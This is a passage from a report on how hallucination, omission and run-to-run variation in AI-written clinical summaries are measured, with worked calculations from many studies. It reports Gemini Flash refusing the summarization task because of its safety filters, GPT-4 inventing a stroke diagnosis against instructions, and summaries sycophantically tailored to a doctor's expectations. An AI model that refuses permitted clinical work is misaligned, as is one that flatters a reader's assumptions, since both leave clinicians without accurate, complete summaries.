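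The 1.47% is therefore an average over good and bad prompts, and doesn't describe any one product. It also includes an experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes, and they hallucinated slightly more than the AI but omitted less. Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful prompting can bring errors below the rates in doctors' notes. Their evidence is limited because they revised the prompts and measured the improvement on largely the same 25 transcripts, and a prompt that fits those consultations may do worse on new ones. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could also be due to chance. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's own product.

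### Williams's 100 emergency summaries

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) used real records and counted differently. The study randomly sampled 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, all by adults who then went home or to another facility. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo each summarized the clinician's note from every visit, typically about 800 words long. Two emergency medicine residents compared every summary with the note.

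| Share of summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors at all | 33% | 10% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| At least one omission | 47% | 50% |

A senior emergency physician then scored the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. Two were omissions. One summary left out that the team had activated the hospital's stroke protocol, and another left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye. The third, which scored 6, was a hallucination. The summary gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when the patient had a migraine.

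Defenders of averages can cite the average of 0.57, since most of the errors were trivial, but someone who wants every statement to match the record would cite the 6, because the patient's next doctor would have read about a stroke that never happened.

But the false stroke was partly a product of the research method. To protect privacy, software had blacked out parts of the notes, and GPT-4 filled in the missing diagnosis. Fifteen of its 48 hallucinations came from filling in blacked-out text. In ordinary use the model would have seen the original words. Real notes also have gaps, though, and it is worrying that GPT-4 filled one with a specific and alarming diagnosis after the prompt had told it to add nothing. Most of the other hallucinations were about what should happen after the visit. Eleven were specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, and seven were advice, missing from the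 note, on when to return to the emergency department.

### From sentences to whole summaries

A hallucination rate of 1.47% sounds far better than one of 42%, but the first is a share of sentences and the second a share of summaries. If each sentence has the same probability *p* of containing a hallucination, and errors are independent, the probability that a summary of *n* sentences contains at least one is:

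1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.0147 (roughly one sentence in 68) and *n* = 30, this is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, so about 36% of 30-sentence notes have something false in them.

| Hallucinated sentences | 10-sentence summary | 30-sentence summary | 60-sentence summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.47% | 14% | 36% | 59% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Real errors tend to cluster in the same notes rather than occur independently, so more notes are free of them than the formula predicts. The notes in Asgari's study averaged 29 sentences, so the formula predicts that 35% of them had a hallucination. Treating experiment 5, which had many errors, separately from the other 17 lowers the prediction to about 31%, and accounting for further clustering within experiments would lower it again.

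The reverse conversion gives a rate per sentence for GPT-4's emergency summaries. They had a median of 235 words, or about 16 sentences, assuming 15 words per sentence. The 48 hallucinations in 100 summaries then come to about 3% of sentences, or 2% without the blacked-out text. The two studies' results are therefore much closer than their headline figures, and the different source texts and reviewers could easily explain the remaining gap.

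*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure is Asgari's rate per sentence. Before a hospital can rank products by these rates, it needs to know the unit of each rate and the length of the summaries.

### Newer figures

Both studies used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and several generations of models have followed it. There is less newer evidence than one would expect given how many hospitals use these tools. Taylor and colleagues published in April 2026, but the notes they studied date from 2024. Physicians reported hallucinations in 11.5% of those notes and omissions in 18%.

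A more recent pilot at Stanford University, from August to October 2025, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft hospital course summaries. Physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported hallucinations in two, inaccuracies in 20 and omissions in 25, and judged that 88 had no potential for harm. Some of the difference between this 2% hallucination rate and GPT-4's 42% may be real improvement, but the Stanford physicians were busy with patients and commented on a minority of the drafts, whereas Williams's reviewers searched every summary for errors. The Stanford rate is also higher, between 20% and 22%, under the broader definition that Asgari and colleagues use, which covers any unsupported text.

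Hallucinations can become less frequent without becoming less severe. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a May 2026 study from a 290-bed hospital in Japan, graded errors by Asgari's criteria. Ten of 19 hallucinations were major, including five of the six fabrications. The numbers are small, but the proportion of hallucinations graded major is at least as high as the 44% in Asgari's study.

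### When a sensible inference counts as a hallucination

All these rates depend on what reviewers accept as support. A useful summary often includes conclusions that doctors draw from what they see and hear, but a strict checker can mark these as false.

In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o summarise 31 recorded calls to cardiologists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The calls came from smaller hospitals that wanted to transfer patients with a suspected heart attack. Two resident physicians listened to each call and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Freedom from hallucination, which meant that everything in the summary could be verified from the audio, averaged 4.4, tied with thoroughness for the lowest score.

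Many of the statements that the raters marked down were reasonable. The model had used vital signs, or a description of the patient as pale or sweating, to infer whether the patient's circulation was stable. In another call the referring doctor mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis, and the summary gave the diagnosis as hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. The raters reported these inferences as absent from the call, not as wrong. Other statements were real errors. Several times a summary listed a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready, and two summaries put events in the wrong order.

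The raters gave identical scores only 62% of the time. Their weighted kappa averaged 0.19, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wrenn and colleagues suggest scoring fabrication and valid inference separately.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by researchers at the medical software company Augnito, measures how much the hallucination rate depends on what counts as a hallucination. The researchers had an AI judge check notes from 100 consultations twice. They first told it to reject anything not stated outright in the conversation, and the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. They then let it accept synonyms and reasonable medical inferences and consult a database of medical terms. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found in the same notes.

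Part of that fall comes from correcting bad checks. The strict judge had rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used its brand name, Zestril, and "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". Defenders of faithfulness would not want either term rejected. Statements that add information are harder to judge. The lenient judge accepted that a patient was "alert, in no acute distress", which nobody in the consultation had said, and a suggestion of referral to a specialist that the doctor had never made. The same sample note records a "15 pack-year" smoking history, but the patient had said only that he smoked for about 15 years. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, so if he smoked half a pack a day, the true figure would be half as large.

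An inference can also be plausible and wrong. Confusion in someone with cirrhosis may come from low blood sugar or a bleed in the brain, and a doctor who reads "hepatic encephalopathy" may stop looking for other causes. The strict view seems right that a summary should not present the model's conclusion as a doctor's diagnosis, but it doesn't have to exclude that conclusion. If the summary reports the confusion and the cirrhosis and marks the diagnosis as a possibility, the reader can judge it. Wrenn and colleagues similarly warn that a wrong classification is more dangerous when the summary leaves out the underlying vital signs.

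### When the record is wrong or incomplete

A summary can match the record and still be false. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats everything in the chart as true, although charts contain wrong diagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text copied from earlier notes. A correction in a new note doesn't remove the error from the old one. Suppose Mrs Hale used to take 2.5 mg of apixaban and an old clinic letter still lists that dose. A summary with either the old dose or the current one would match a passage in her record. VeriFact gives its judge the date of each note, but changing how the facts' dates and order were presented made little difference to its accuracy, so it may not reliably use the newer dose.

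Records also lack much of what doctors know. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split doctors' discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays in MIMIC-III into 33,522 facts. A language model then checked each fact against the notes from earlier in the stay and found support for only 18.8%. It found support for 65.4% and 63.5% of the facts in summaries that two AI models wrote from the same notes.

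Doctors didn't necessarily invent the other 81.2%. They had talked to patients and colleagues, decided on medicines and follow-up on the day of discharge, and could see laboratory results and medication orders that the researchers left out. Shortened records don't seem to explain the low share either. The researchers cut the later notes from 86 of the 200 stays to fit the AI models' small input limit, but the share was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 stays with complete notes. The checker seems fairly reliable, since clinicians agreed with it about whether the notes supported 19 of 20 facts, although 20 is a small sample.

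This weakens the common practice of scoring an AI's summary against a doctor's, because a model can't recover facts that its notes don't contain. Dua and colleagues propose a method called FairSumEval, which asks two questions about every fact in either summary: do the notes support it, and does the other summary include it? They then calculate the overlap separately for supported and unsupported facts:

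overlap = shared facts ÷ (doctor's facts + AI's facts − shared facts)

For one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, the doctors' summaries had 6,301 supported facts and the AI's had 6,814. The AI's summaries covered 2,091 of the doctors' facts, and the doctors' summaries covered 3,240 of the AI's. The two counts differ because a single fact in one summary may match several in the other, so the method uses their mean, 2,665.5. The overlap is 2,665.5 ÷ (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5), or 0.255. For unsupported facts, the average overlap per stay was only 0.030.

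Across the 200 stays, ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, correlated more strongly with the overlap in unsupported facts (0.49) than with the overlap in supported facts (0.10). Tuning a model to raise ROUGE-L might therefore reward it for guessing what the doctor would write.

A rule that every statement must match the earlier notes would reject about four-fifths of what doctors put in a discharge summary. Supporters can reply that the rule is meant for AI drafts. A doctor who writes a fact that isn't in the notes may have learned it at the bedside, but a model given only the notes has no such source, and about a third of the models' facts also lacked support. That is a good reason to hold doctors and models to different standards of evidence. Once a doctor has edited a draft, it contains things only the doctor knows, and Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact to be less accurate on such text.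 A hospital would therefore do better to check the draft before the doctor opens it, while every statement should still have a source in the record.

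## The view that consistency is a safety requirement

A hospital could check one draft for Mrs Hale, find nothing false and nothing important missing, and still not know what the next draft from the same record would contain. Some people therefore consider a system safe only if it does equally well every time. Their argument goes like this:

1. Each patient gets one run. A hospital may know that its system keeps 95% of important facts on average, but Mrs Hale's doctor has a single draft, and the apixaban is either in it or not.
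2. The reader can't see what another run would have included. A draft without the apixaban looks just as finished as a draft with it.
3. Nobody can learn or guard against a gap that moves. Doctors could get used to looking up anticoagulants if the system always left them out, but they can't prepare for a different omission each time.
4. A hospital therefore has to measure how much its summaries vary between runs, and keep that variation small, before it relies on a good average or on one clean check.

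The weakest part of this view is the claim that nobody can guard against a gap that differs from one draft to the next, because software can run the model several times and compare the drafts.

### How a summary sways its reader

Variation between runs matters more if different versions lead doctors to different decisions. Goodman, Yi and Morgan (2024) argued in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy* that this can happen even when the summaries are accurate. Differences in length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations and subsequent decisions", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024). A family doctor who reads about Mrs Hale's lung nodule in the first line will probably plan her next visit differently from one who reads about it in the last.

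EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes the small test behind the essay. Goodman and her co-authors gave GPT-4 the same discharge documents and prompt more than once, and the summaries differed in which conditions they listed and which parts of the patient's history they emphasised. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia.

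The essay calls this second effect sycophancy and, as quoted in Pulse+IT, compares it to an eager personal assistant tailoring answers to the boss's expectations. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could get a summary that emphasizes the evidence for it, and take that as confirmation. Some tailoring is useful, since a doctor worried about the heart doesn't need every detail of an old knee operation. It becomes dangerous when the summary plays down evidence against the doctor's first guess.

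The essay is an opinion piece with a few examples. It didn't measure how often summaries varied or test whether the differences changed any doctor's decision. Goodman said that this would take clinical studies.

### Why two runs differ

The most familiar cause is sampling, the random draw of each token from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is:

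*p*^(1/*T*) ÷ (the sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all tokens)

At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability and rescaling so that they add up to 100%. A 97% chance of "penicillin" after "allergic to" rises to about 99.95%. But the choice of what to write about next is often much closer. If the model gives 55% to a sentence about apixaban and 45% to moving on to the allergy, the split only becomes 60% to 40%. A lower temperature is therefore much better at preventing odd words than at making the choice of facts predictable.

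At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same text. When a model runs on a cloud provider's computers, the text often varies anyway, because the arithmetic can differ slightly between runs. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On a machine that keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. The processors that run language models add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the number of requests they process together. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite research that traces part of the variation at temperature 0 to this effect.

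A rounding difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, but a long text has many near ties. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), which tested models that remove identifying details from patients' notes, points out that one changed token early in a long output changes everything after it. The provider may also send identical requests to different kinds of hardware. This variation can be avoided. Bellibatlu and colleagues got exactly the same output every time at temperature 0 when they ran small models on their own equipment.

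Prompt wording is another cause, and it matters most for tools such as Stanford's ChatEHR, where clinicians type their own requests. In *SPeC*, Chuang, Tang and colleagues (2023) gave Flan-T5, an older Google model, a chest X-ray report and two prompts with similar meanings. The report said that doctors had removed a line from a vein, a chest drain was still in place, and there was a pocket of air around the right lung. One prompt asked for the patient's current status, history, test results and treatment plan, and the resulting summary correctly described the pocket of air. The other asked for a "concise overview" of the diagnosis, treatment plan and prognosis, and the resulting summary wrongly said the drain had been removed and raised a concern about pneumonia, which the report never mentioned. Chuang and colleagues also trained an add-on that reduced the variation between prompts by up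 to 43.1%.

Many prompts include example summaries for the model to imitate, and the choice of examples can matter as much as the instruction. In *SummQA at MEDIQA-Chat 2023*, by Mathur, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), an OpenAI model summarised sections of conversations between doctors and patients. Its ROUGE-1 score was 17.3 with a fixed set of examples for each type of section and 39.2 with examples picked to suit each conversation. Each score came from a single run with fairly random sampling, so chance could explain part of the gap, though probably not much of it.

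A fair test of prompt sensitivity has to change the words without changing the facts. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) sets out ten ways to do this for medical questions, including expanding abbreviations, swapping clinical terms for everyday ones and reordering sentences. Its rules forbid changes to numbers, negations, doses, disease severity or the side of the body. If the rewording altered these facts, the correct answer could change too, and a tester could mistake that change for instability.

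Finally, the model itself can change. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, a 2026 study of chatbots' answers to parents, warns that the same question can get a different answer after an update or a change to the provider's hidden instructions. Some providers let customers set a seed, a number meant to fix the random draws, and label each response with a code for the system's configuration. According to *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, responses still differed under the same code in experiments. The review recommends running the model locally and locking its version. A hospital that does both should get very repeatable summaries, though they may repeat the same mistakes.

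### How to measure agreement between runs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this kind of variation in its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled software. The guidance defines repeatability as "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions", and reproducibility as the closeness of agreement under "different, pre-specified" conditions. Random sampling therefore lowers repeatability, and sensitivity to the prompt lowers reproducibility.

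Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, turned these definitions into scores. For semantic repeatability, they run the same prompt *R* times and convert each output into a single embedding, or list of numbers. They then calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. With *e*ᵣ as the embedding of run *r*, the average over all pairs is:

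*S* = [2 ÷ (*R*(*R* − 1))] × Σ cos(*e*ᵣ, *e*ₛ), for all pairs with *r* < *s*

Semantic repeatability = (*S* + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose three drafts of Mrs Hale's summary have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.8. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a semantic repeatability of 0.9. This rescaling also makes the score look better, because unrelated texts would score 0.5.

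To measure semantic reproducibility, Shyr and colleagues average the embeddings of all runs under each prompt and compare the averages. They also calculate an internal version of each score from the model's token probabilities. Internal repeatability is close to 1 when one token is far more likely than the others at every step, and 0 when all the candidates are equally likely. It can be low just because the model has several synonyms to choose from, which would not harm the patient.

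The study tested three models with five prompts on 608 cases, of which 518 were exam questions and 90 were real patients with rare diseases. It ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 912,000 generations. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets of cases.

Shyr and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4 was more consistent on the exam questions it had answered correctly. For four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. For the fifth, which prompted intuitive reasoning, correct answers had higher internal repeatability. Reproducibility was not significantly associated with accuracy.

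This is good evidence that a hospital can't use repeatability as a substitute for accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. The study compared the repeatability of 100 new GPT-4 answers with grades physicians had given its answers for an earlier study, so the two measures describe different answers. The task was also diagnosis rather than summarization. An exam question has one correct answer, whereas a summary can keep or omit each of dozens of facts.

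### Repeated notes from the same visit

Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, tested the writing of notes directly. They gave 12 models the transcripts of 112 role-played consultations and had each model write every note ten times at temperature 0. They counted how many of the 45 possible pairs of notes were identical, and used BERTScore to compare the notes with one another and with an expert's note. These are the medians for six of the models:

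| Model | Identical pairs | Similarity between runs | Similarity to expert's note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 100.0 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 100.0 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 96.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 97.4 | 87.3 |

Llama 3.2 1B produced the same note every time, but its notes were the least similar to the experts' of all 12 models. The notes closest to the experts' came from GPT-4o mini, which typically produced a different note each time.

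Carandang and colleagues conclude that all the models are stable because every similarity between runs was above 96. That seems too generous. Most of the models' notes scored between 83 and 87 against notes by a different author, so notes that score in the high nineties could still have real differences. Medians can also hide unusual runs: Llama 3.1 70B has a median of 100 even though a fifth of its pairs were not identical.

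In an earlier study, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) counted facts and found much more variation. They had GPT-4 write three notes for each of 14 simulated visits, then checked them against a list of the facts each note should contain. On average, only 53% of the facts were correct in all three notes, with individual visits ranging from 22% to 79%. Nearly 30% were correct in just one or two of the three notes.

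These numbers give a rough split between fixed and random failures. About 17% of the facts were never correct. The 30% that were correct in only some notes must have been missing or wrong in one or two of the three, so they add failures on another 10% to 20% of the facts in a typical note. Between a third and a half of the failures in a typical note would therefore have been absent from at least one of the other two.

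The study has clear limits. GPT-4 has long been out of date, and the prompt was a single line with no instructions about what to include. All three requests for each visit were also made in the same chat, so the model had its earlier notes in context when it wrote the later ones.

### Similar wording and the same facts

The two studies disagree mainly because they measured different things. Mrs Hale's draft has 44 words. Suppose another run produces the same text plus the eight-word sentence "She takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day". The shorter draft then matches 44 of the longer one's 52 words, or 85%, and BERTScore would probably be higher still, because the other sentences contain similar words. A third draft that stated all the second draft's facts in different words could easily score lower, although it would be just as safe as the second.

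*Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (Lee, 2026) shows that a similarity score can reveal little about the texts being compared. Three models each wrote 20 exercise plans for each of six invented people, at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same average similarity (0.955 and 0.950), but GPT-4.1's 120 plans were all different, while Gemini's 120 included only 33 different texts. Gemini's plans for one person had a similarity of 0.946, although 17 of the 20 didn't make clear how hard the strength exercises should be.

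It is more informative to list the facts that matter and count how many runs include each one. *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, took a similar approach, using GPT-4 to extract the diagnoses from each medical report ten times. All ten runs agreed on every diagnosis for 73.6% of the reports. For one patient, who had recently stopped smoking, five runs recorded a chronic lung disease and five didn't, a split that an average would hide.

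Averages can also stay steady while individual items change. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a 2026 study of patients awaiting knee replacements, overall performance was similar across three runs, but any two runs disagreed on 14 to 20 of 408 labels (95.1% to 96.6% agreement).

### Fifty summaries of one heart attack

Laxman (2026), in *Stochastic Incompleteness*, counted facts in this way for a single patient with a heart attack. Eight models each went through the same 30-step conversation about the case 50 times, summarising it at the end of each run. Laxman scored the summaries for 16 important facts, including the blockage of the left anterior descending artery, which supplies much of the front of the heart.

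Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, mentioned the blocked artery in only 22% of its 50 summaries, although it identified the blockage correctly when asked directly. Laxman found no invented facts in any of them, so all 50 would have passed a check of each statement against the record, including the 39 that left out the blockage. Laxman calls this failure stochastic incompleteness, meaning that a summary is accurate but leaves out different facts from run to run.

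The artery case also shows why agreement between runs is a poor goal in itself. If each run has a 22% chance of including the blockage, two runs will agree about it 66% of the time (0.22² + 0.78²), usually because both leave it out.

Laxman goes further and argues that accuracy and predictability are independent. The correlation between the two across the eight models was −0.24 (*p* = 0.56), but eight models are far too few to show independence. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to 0.56, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or moderately positive.

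The measure of predictability is also indirect. It divides the variation in a model's answers after the conversation by the variation without it. A model that barely varied without the conversation could therefore get a bad ratio from a modest amount of variation after it. The paper has only one case and one author. It reports 12,000 responses per model, but 50 conversations of 30 steps make 1,500, so the larger number is probably the total for all eight models. The 22% is a good reason to test other systems for this failure, but it isn't an estimate of how often they have it.

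Gemini Flash shows the risk of valuing predictability too highly. It was among the most predictable models, but its summaries contained only 16% of the important facts because its safety filters kept making it refuse the task.

### Dangerous answers that appear in one run of three

*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with newer models, looked at advice on diagnosis and treatment. It gave six models 54 difficult emergency cases, three times each. Two emergency physicians scored the 972 answers without knowing which model had written them, and 44 of the answers were dangerous.

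Those 44 answers came from 34 combinations of a model and a case. In 31 of the 34, the model gave a dangerous answer in only one or two of its three runs. A test with one run per case would have found about 15 of the 34 on average, and repeating the test would have found a different set.

In one case, a 76-year-old man seemed to be having a stroke, but his blood pressure differed between his arms. He had a tear in the wall of his aorta, and drugs that prevent clots could have killed him. DeepSeek R1 identified the danger in two runs but recommended aspirin and another anti-clotting drug in the third.

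Average scores didn't capture some of this. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar averages (12.9 and 13.1 out of 15), but GPT-5.1 gave 12 dangerous answers compared with Claude's five, and its scores for the same case varied more than twice as much between runs. The averages were still informative, because the two models with the highest averages, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1, also gave the fewest dangerous answers. Of their answers, 1.5% were dangerous, compared with 6.0% for the other four models combined.

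Pass or fail verdicts can also hide variation. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested AI agents that order tests and medicines, running each task five times with the same setup. A small Llama model at a temperature of 0.7 issued orders in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs but not in others. Yet the benchmark still marked all five runs as failures in 22 of the 43 tasks.

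Finding rare failures takes many runs. If a system leaves out the apixaban in 10% of runs, three test runs have a 27% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9³). The chance rises to 41% with five runs and 99.5% with 50. The study of chatbots' answers to parents recommends repeating high-risk prompts three to five times, which would usually catch an omission that occurs in half of runs but miss one that occurs in a tenth of them.

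### Two systems that keep nine facts in ten

Suppose 1,000 patients have records like Mrs Hale's, each with ten facts. Eight of the facts matter to the patient's care, and the other two, the guess about the grandson and the bad night, do not. System A always leaves out the same fact, while System B leaves out one of the ten at random. Both keep nine facts in ten, so their average scores are identical.

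| System | Summaries without the anticoagulant | Summaries without at least one fact that matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, always leaves out the bad night | 0 | 0 |
| A, always leaves out the anticoagulant | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A, same gap, but software adds the medication list | 0 | 0 |
| B, leaves out a random fact | 100 | 800 |
| B, and software adds the medication list | 0 | 700 |

System A is clearly safer if it always omits something trivial, or if the hospital has noticed the omission and supplies the missing fact another way. But if System A always omits the anticoagulant and nobody has noticed, System B is safer. It omits the anticoagulant for 100 patients instead of 1,000, and it produces fewer summaries with any important omission. The benefit of consistency therefore depends on someone finding out what the system consistently gets wrong.

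System A would get a perfect repeatability score in every version, including the one that never mentions an anticoagulant. Hospitals should therefore check that a system keeps the important facts before checking whether it keeps them on every run.

The hospital can also reduce random gaps by running the system more than once and combining the drafts. Two drafts from System B will both omit the anticoagulant only once in 100 times. This doesn't help with System A, because its gaps are the same in every draft. In the study by Kernberg and colleagues, about 83% of the facts were correct in at least one of the three notes, compared with roughly 63% to 73% in a typical single note. Comparing drafts can also expose errors. If Mrs Hale's haemoglobin is 10.8 in one draft and 12.8 in another, software can flag the value for a doctor to check.

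This costs more, and simply combining the drafts would also collect every false statement in any of them. An error that appears in all the drafts would remain. But the method weakens the claim that nobody can guard against unpredictable gaps.

### Doctors vary too

Two doctors writing Mrs Hale's discharge summary would probably not choose exactly the same facts, and hospitals have never required them to. In the Groningen study by Mehri and colleagues, the physicians' summaries varied about six times as much in length as the AI's. A hospital that rejects an AI for being inconsistent may therefore keep relying on physicians' summaries that are less consistent.

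The Groningen figures support this reply less than they seem to. They come from different patients, and no doctor summarized the same case twice, so the study didn't measure how consistent a doctor's summaries of the same case would be.

Shyr and colleagues accept that clinicians reach different conclusions, but argue that clinicians can explain their reasoning and put the differences in context. This helps when a colleague can phone the author to ask why the apixaban is missing, but much less when a family doctor reads the summary weeks later and has no reason to suspect an omission.

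The reply is valid against a demand for identical summaries, which no group of doctors could meet either. But it doesn't show whether an AI omits important facts less predictably than doctors do. Liu and colleagues did not have doctors answer their emergency cases, and Carandang and colleagues had only one expert note for each consultation. A fair test would give the same records to several doctors, run the AI several times on each record, and count how often each important fact appears.

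## Does quality change with the kind and length of the record?

Running a system ten times on Mrs Hale's record shows how it handles a five-day stay, but the record of a two-month stay is very different. An average score describes every patient's summary if quality is even across records, but if quality varies, a group of patients can have much worse summaries than the average suggests.

### Omission rates for four kinds of record

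The clearest figures come from *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for flagging likely errors in summaries. To test the method, they first had to count the errors. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the summaries at temperature 0, so differences between models can't explain the results. The source records were 123 conversations and 500 records of each of the other kinds. The compression ratio is the length of the source record divided by the length of the summary.

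| Source record and summary | Mean source length (sentences) | Compression ratio | Omissions | Unsupported sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology findings → impression | 8 | 1.6 | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Conversation with a doctor → visit note | 52 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Rest of the discharge summary → brief hospital course | 115 | 6.7 | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| All notes from a hospital stay → discharge summary | 359 | 10.0 | 61.0% | 8.5% |

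To count omissions, GPT-5 checked every sentence in the source record. A sentence was an omission if, judging by the reference summary, a good summary should keep its information but the AI's summary did not contain it in any wording.

The rates appear to be shares of the important sentences, not of all sentences. In a sample of 16 hospital courses, GPT-5 marked 574 of 1,808 source sentences as important and found 279 of those missing from the summaries. That is 48.6% of the important sentences and 15% of all source sentences.

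Two clinicians independently labelled the same sample, along with 15 conversations and 15 radiology reports. By their labels, the summaries left out about 45% of the important sentences in hospital courses, 15% to 16% in conversations and 9% in radiology reports. The large gap between kinds of record therefore doesn't come from how GPT-5 labelled importance, although the radiology figure is based on only four omissions. No clinician checked the labels for the multi-note discharge summaries, so the 61.0% depends on GPT-5's labels alone. About a fifth of the sentences in those records also repeat earlier text from the same stay, and a fact that appears in five notes counts five times, whether or not the summary includes it.

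The mean of the four omission rates is (9.3 + 11.4 + 48.6 + 61.0) ÷ 4, or about 33%, and none of the four is within 15 percentage points of it. A doctor who relied on this figure would overestimate omissions in radiology impressions and greatly underestimate them in discharge summaries.

A hospital's average would also depend on its mix of records. The same software would have a mean omission rate of 14.5% on 900 radiology impressions and 100 discharge summaries, but 55.8% on 100 impressions and 900 discharge summaries. A supplier could improve its published average just by testing on more radiology reports.

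The share of unsupported sentences varies much less. Its mean is 6.4%, and all four kinds of record are within about two points of that. The average is therefore a fair guide to how often this model's sentences lack support, but a very poor guide to how much the model leaves out.

### How much compression explains

In these four kinds of record, omissions rise with the compression ratio, and the sample that clinicians labelled suggests that lack of space is the reason. A hospital course had about 36 important source sentences, and the AI's summary had about 14 sentences. To keep everything, the model would have had to fit two to three important sentences into each of its own. It kept about 18 of the 36. A conversation had only 12 important sentences, and the visit note had about 31 sentences.

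Length alone seems to matter less when the summary can grow with the record. The conversations were more than six times as long as the radiology findings, but the compression ratios were almost the same and the omission rate was only two points higher.

Compression doesn't fully explain the omissions, though. Bedi and colleagues also had the model shorten biomedical research articles into abstracts. The abstracts had the highest compression ratio, 12.9, but their omission rate of 43.5% was lower than the rates for hospital courses and discharge summaries. Research articles have a standard structure and usually state their main results more than once, which probably makes the important sentences easier to find than in ward notes.

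Longer records are often compressed more because some tools write about the same amount for every patient. Epic's tool in Groningen did this, averaging 124 words per summary. At that length, the compression ratio is 10 for a 1,240-word record and 100 for a 12,400-word record.

### Evidence that longer records make summaries worse

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) tested a nine-item rating scale for AI summaries on 200 patients in Wisconsin and Illinois. Each patient had notes from three to five earlier visits or stays, with a median total of 2,971 words. Seven physicians rated the summaries, and they tended to rate summaries of longer notes as less thorough. The correlation was −0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, so length accounts for roughly a tenth (0.31 squared) of the variation in how the summaries ranked for thoroughness.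 The correlations with length were weaker for organisation (−0.19) and succinctness (−0.20).

The physicians also disagreed more about thoroughness when the notes were long, probably because two raters can easily find different important facts in a long chart.

The −0.31 is hard to apply to a real product because the researchers wanted summaries of very uneven quality. Two weaker models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, wrote half of them under instructions to make mistakes. GPT-4o wrote the other half, some under similar instructions. Llama 3 8B also had a limit of about 8,000 tokens for the notes, prompt and summary combined. A quarter of the patients had notes of more than 7,464 tokens, so some of the longest charts may not have fit.

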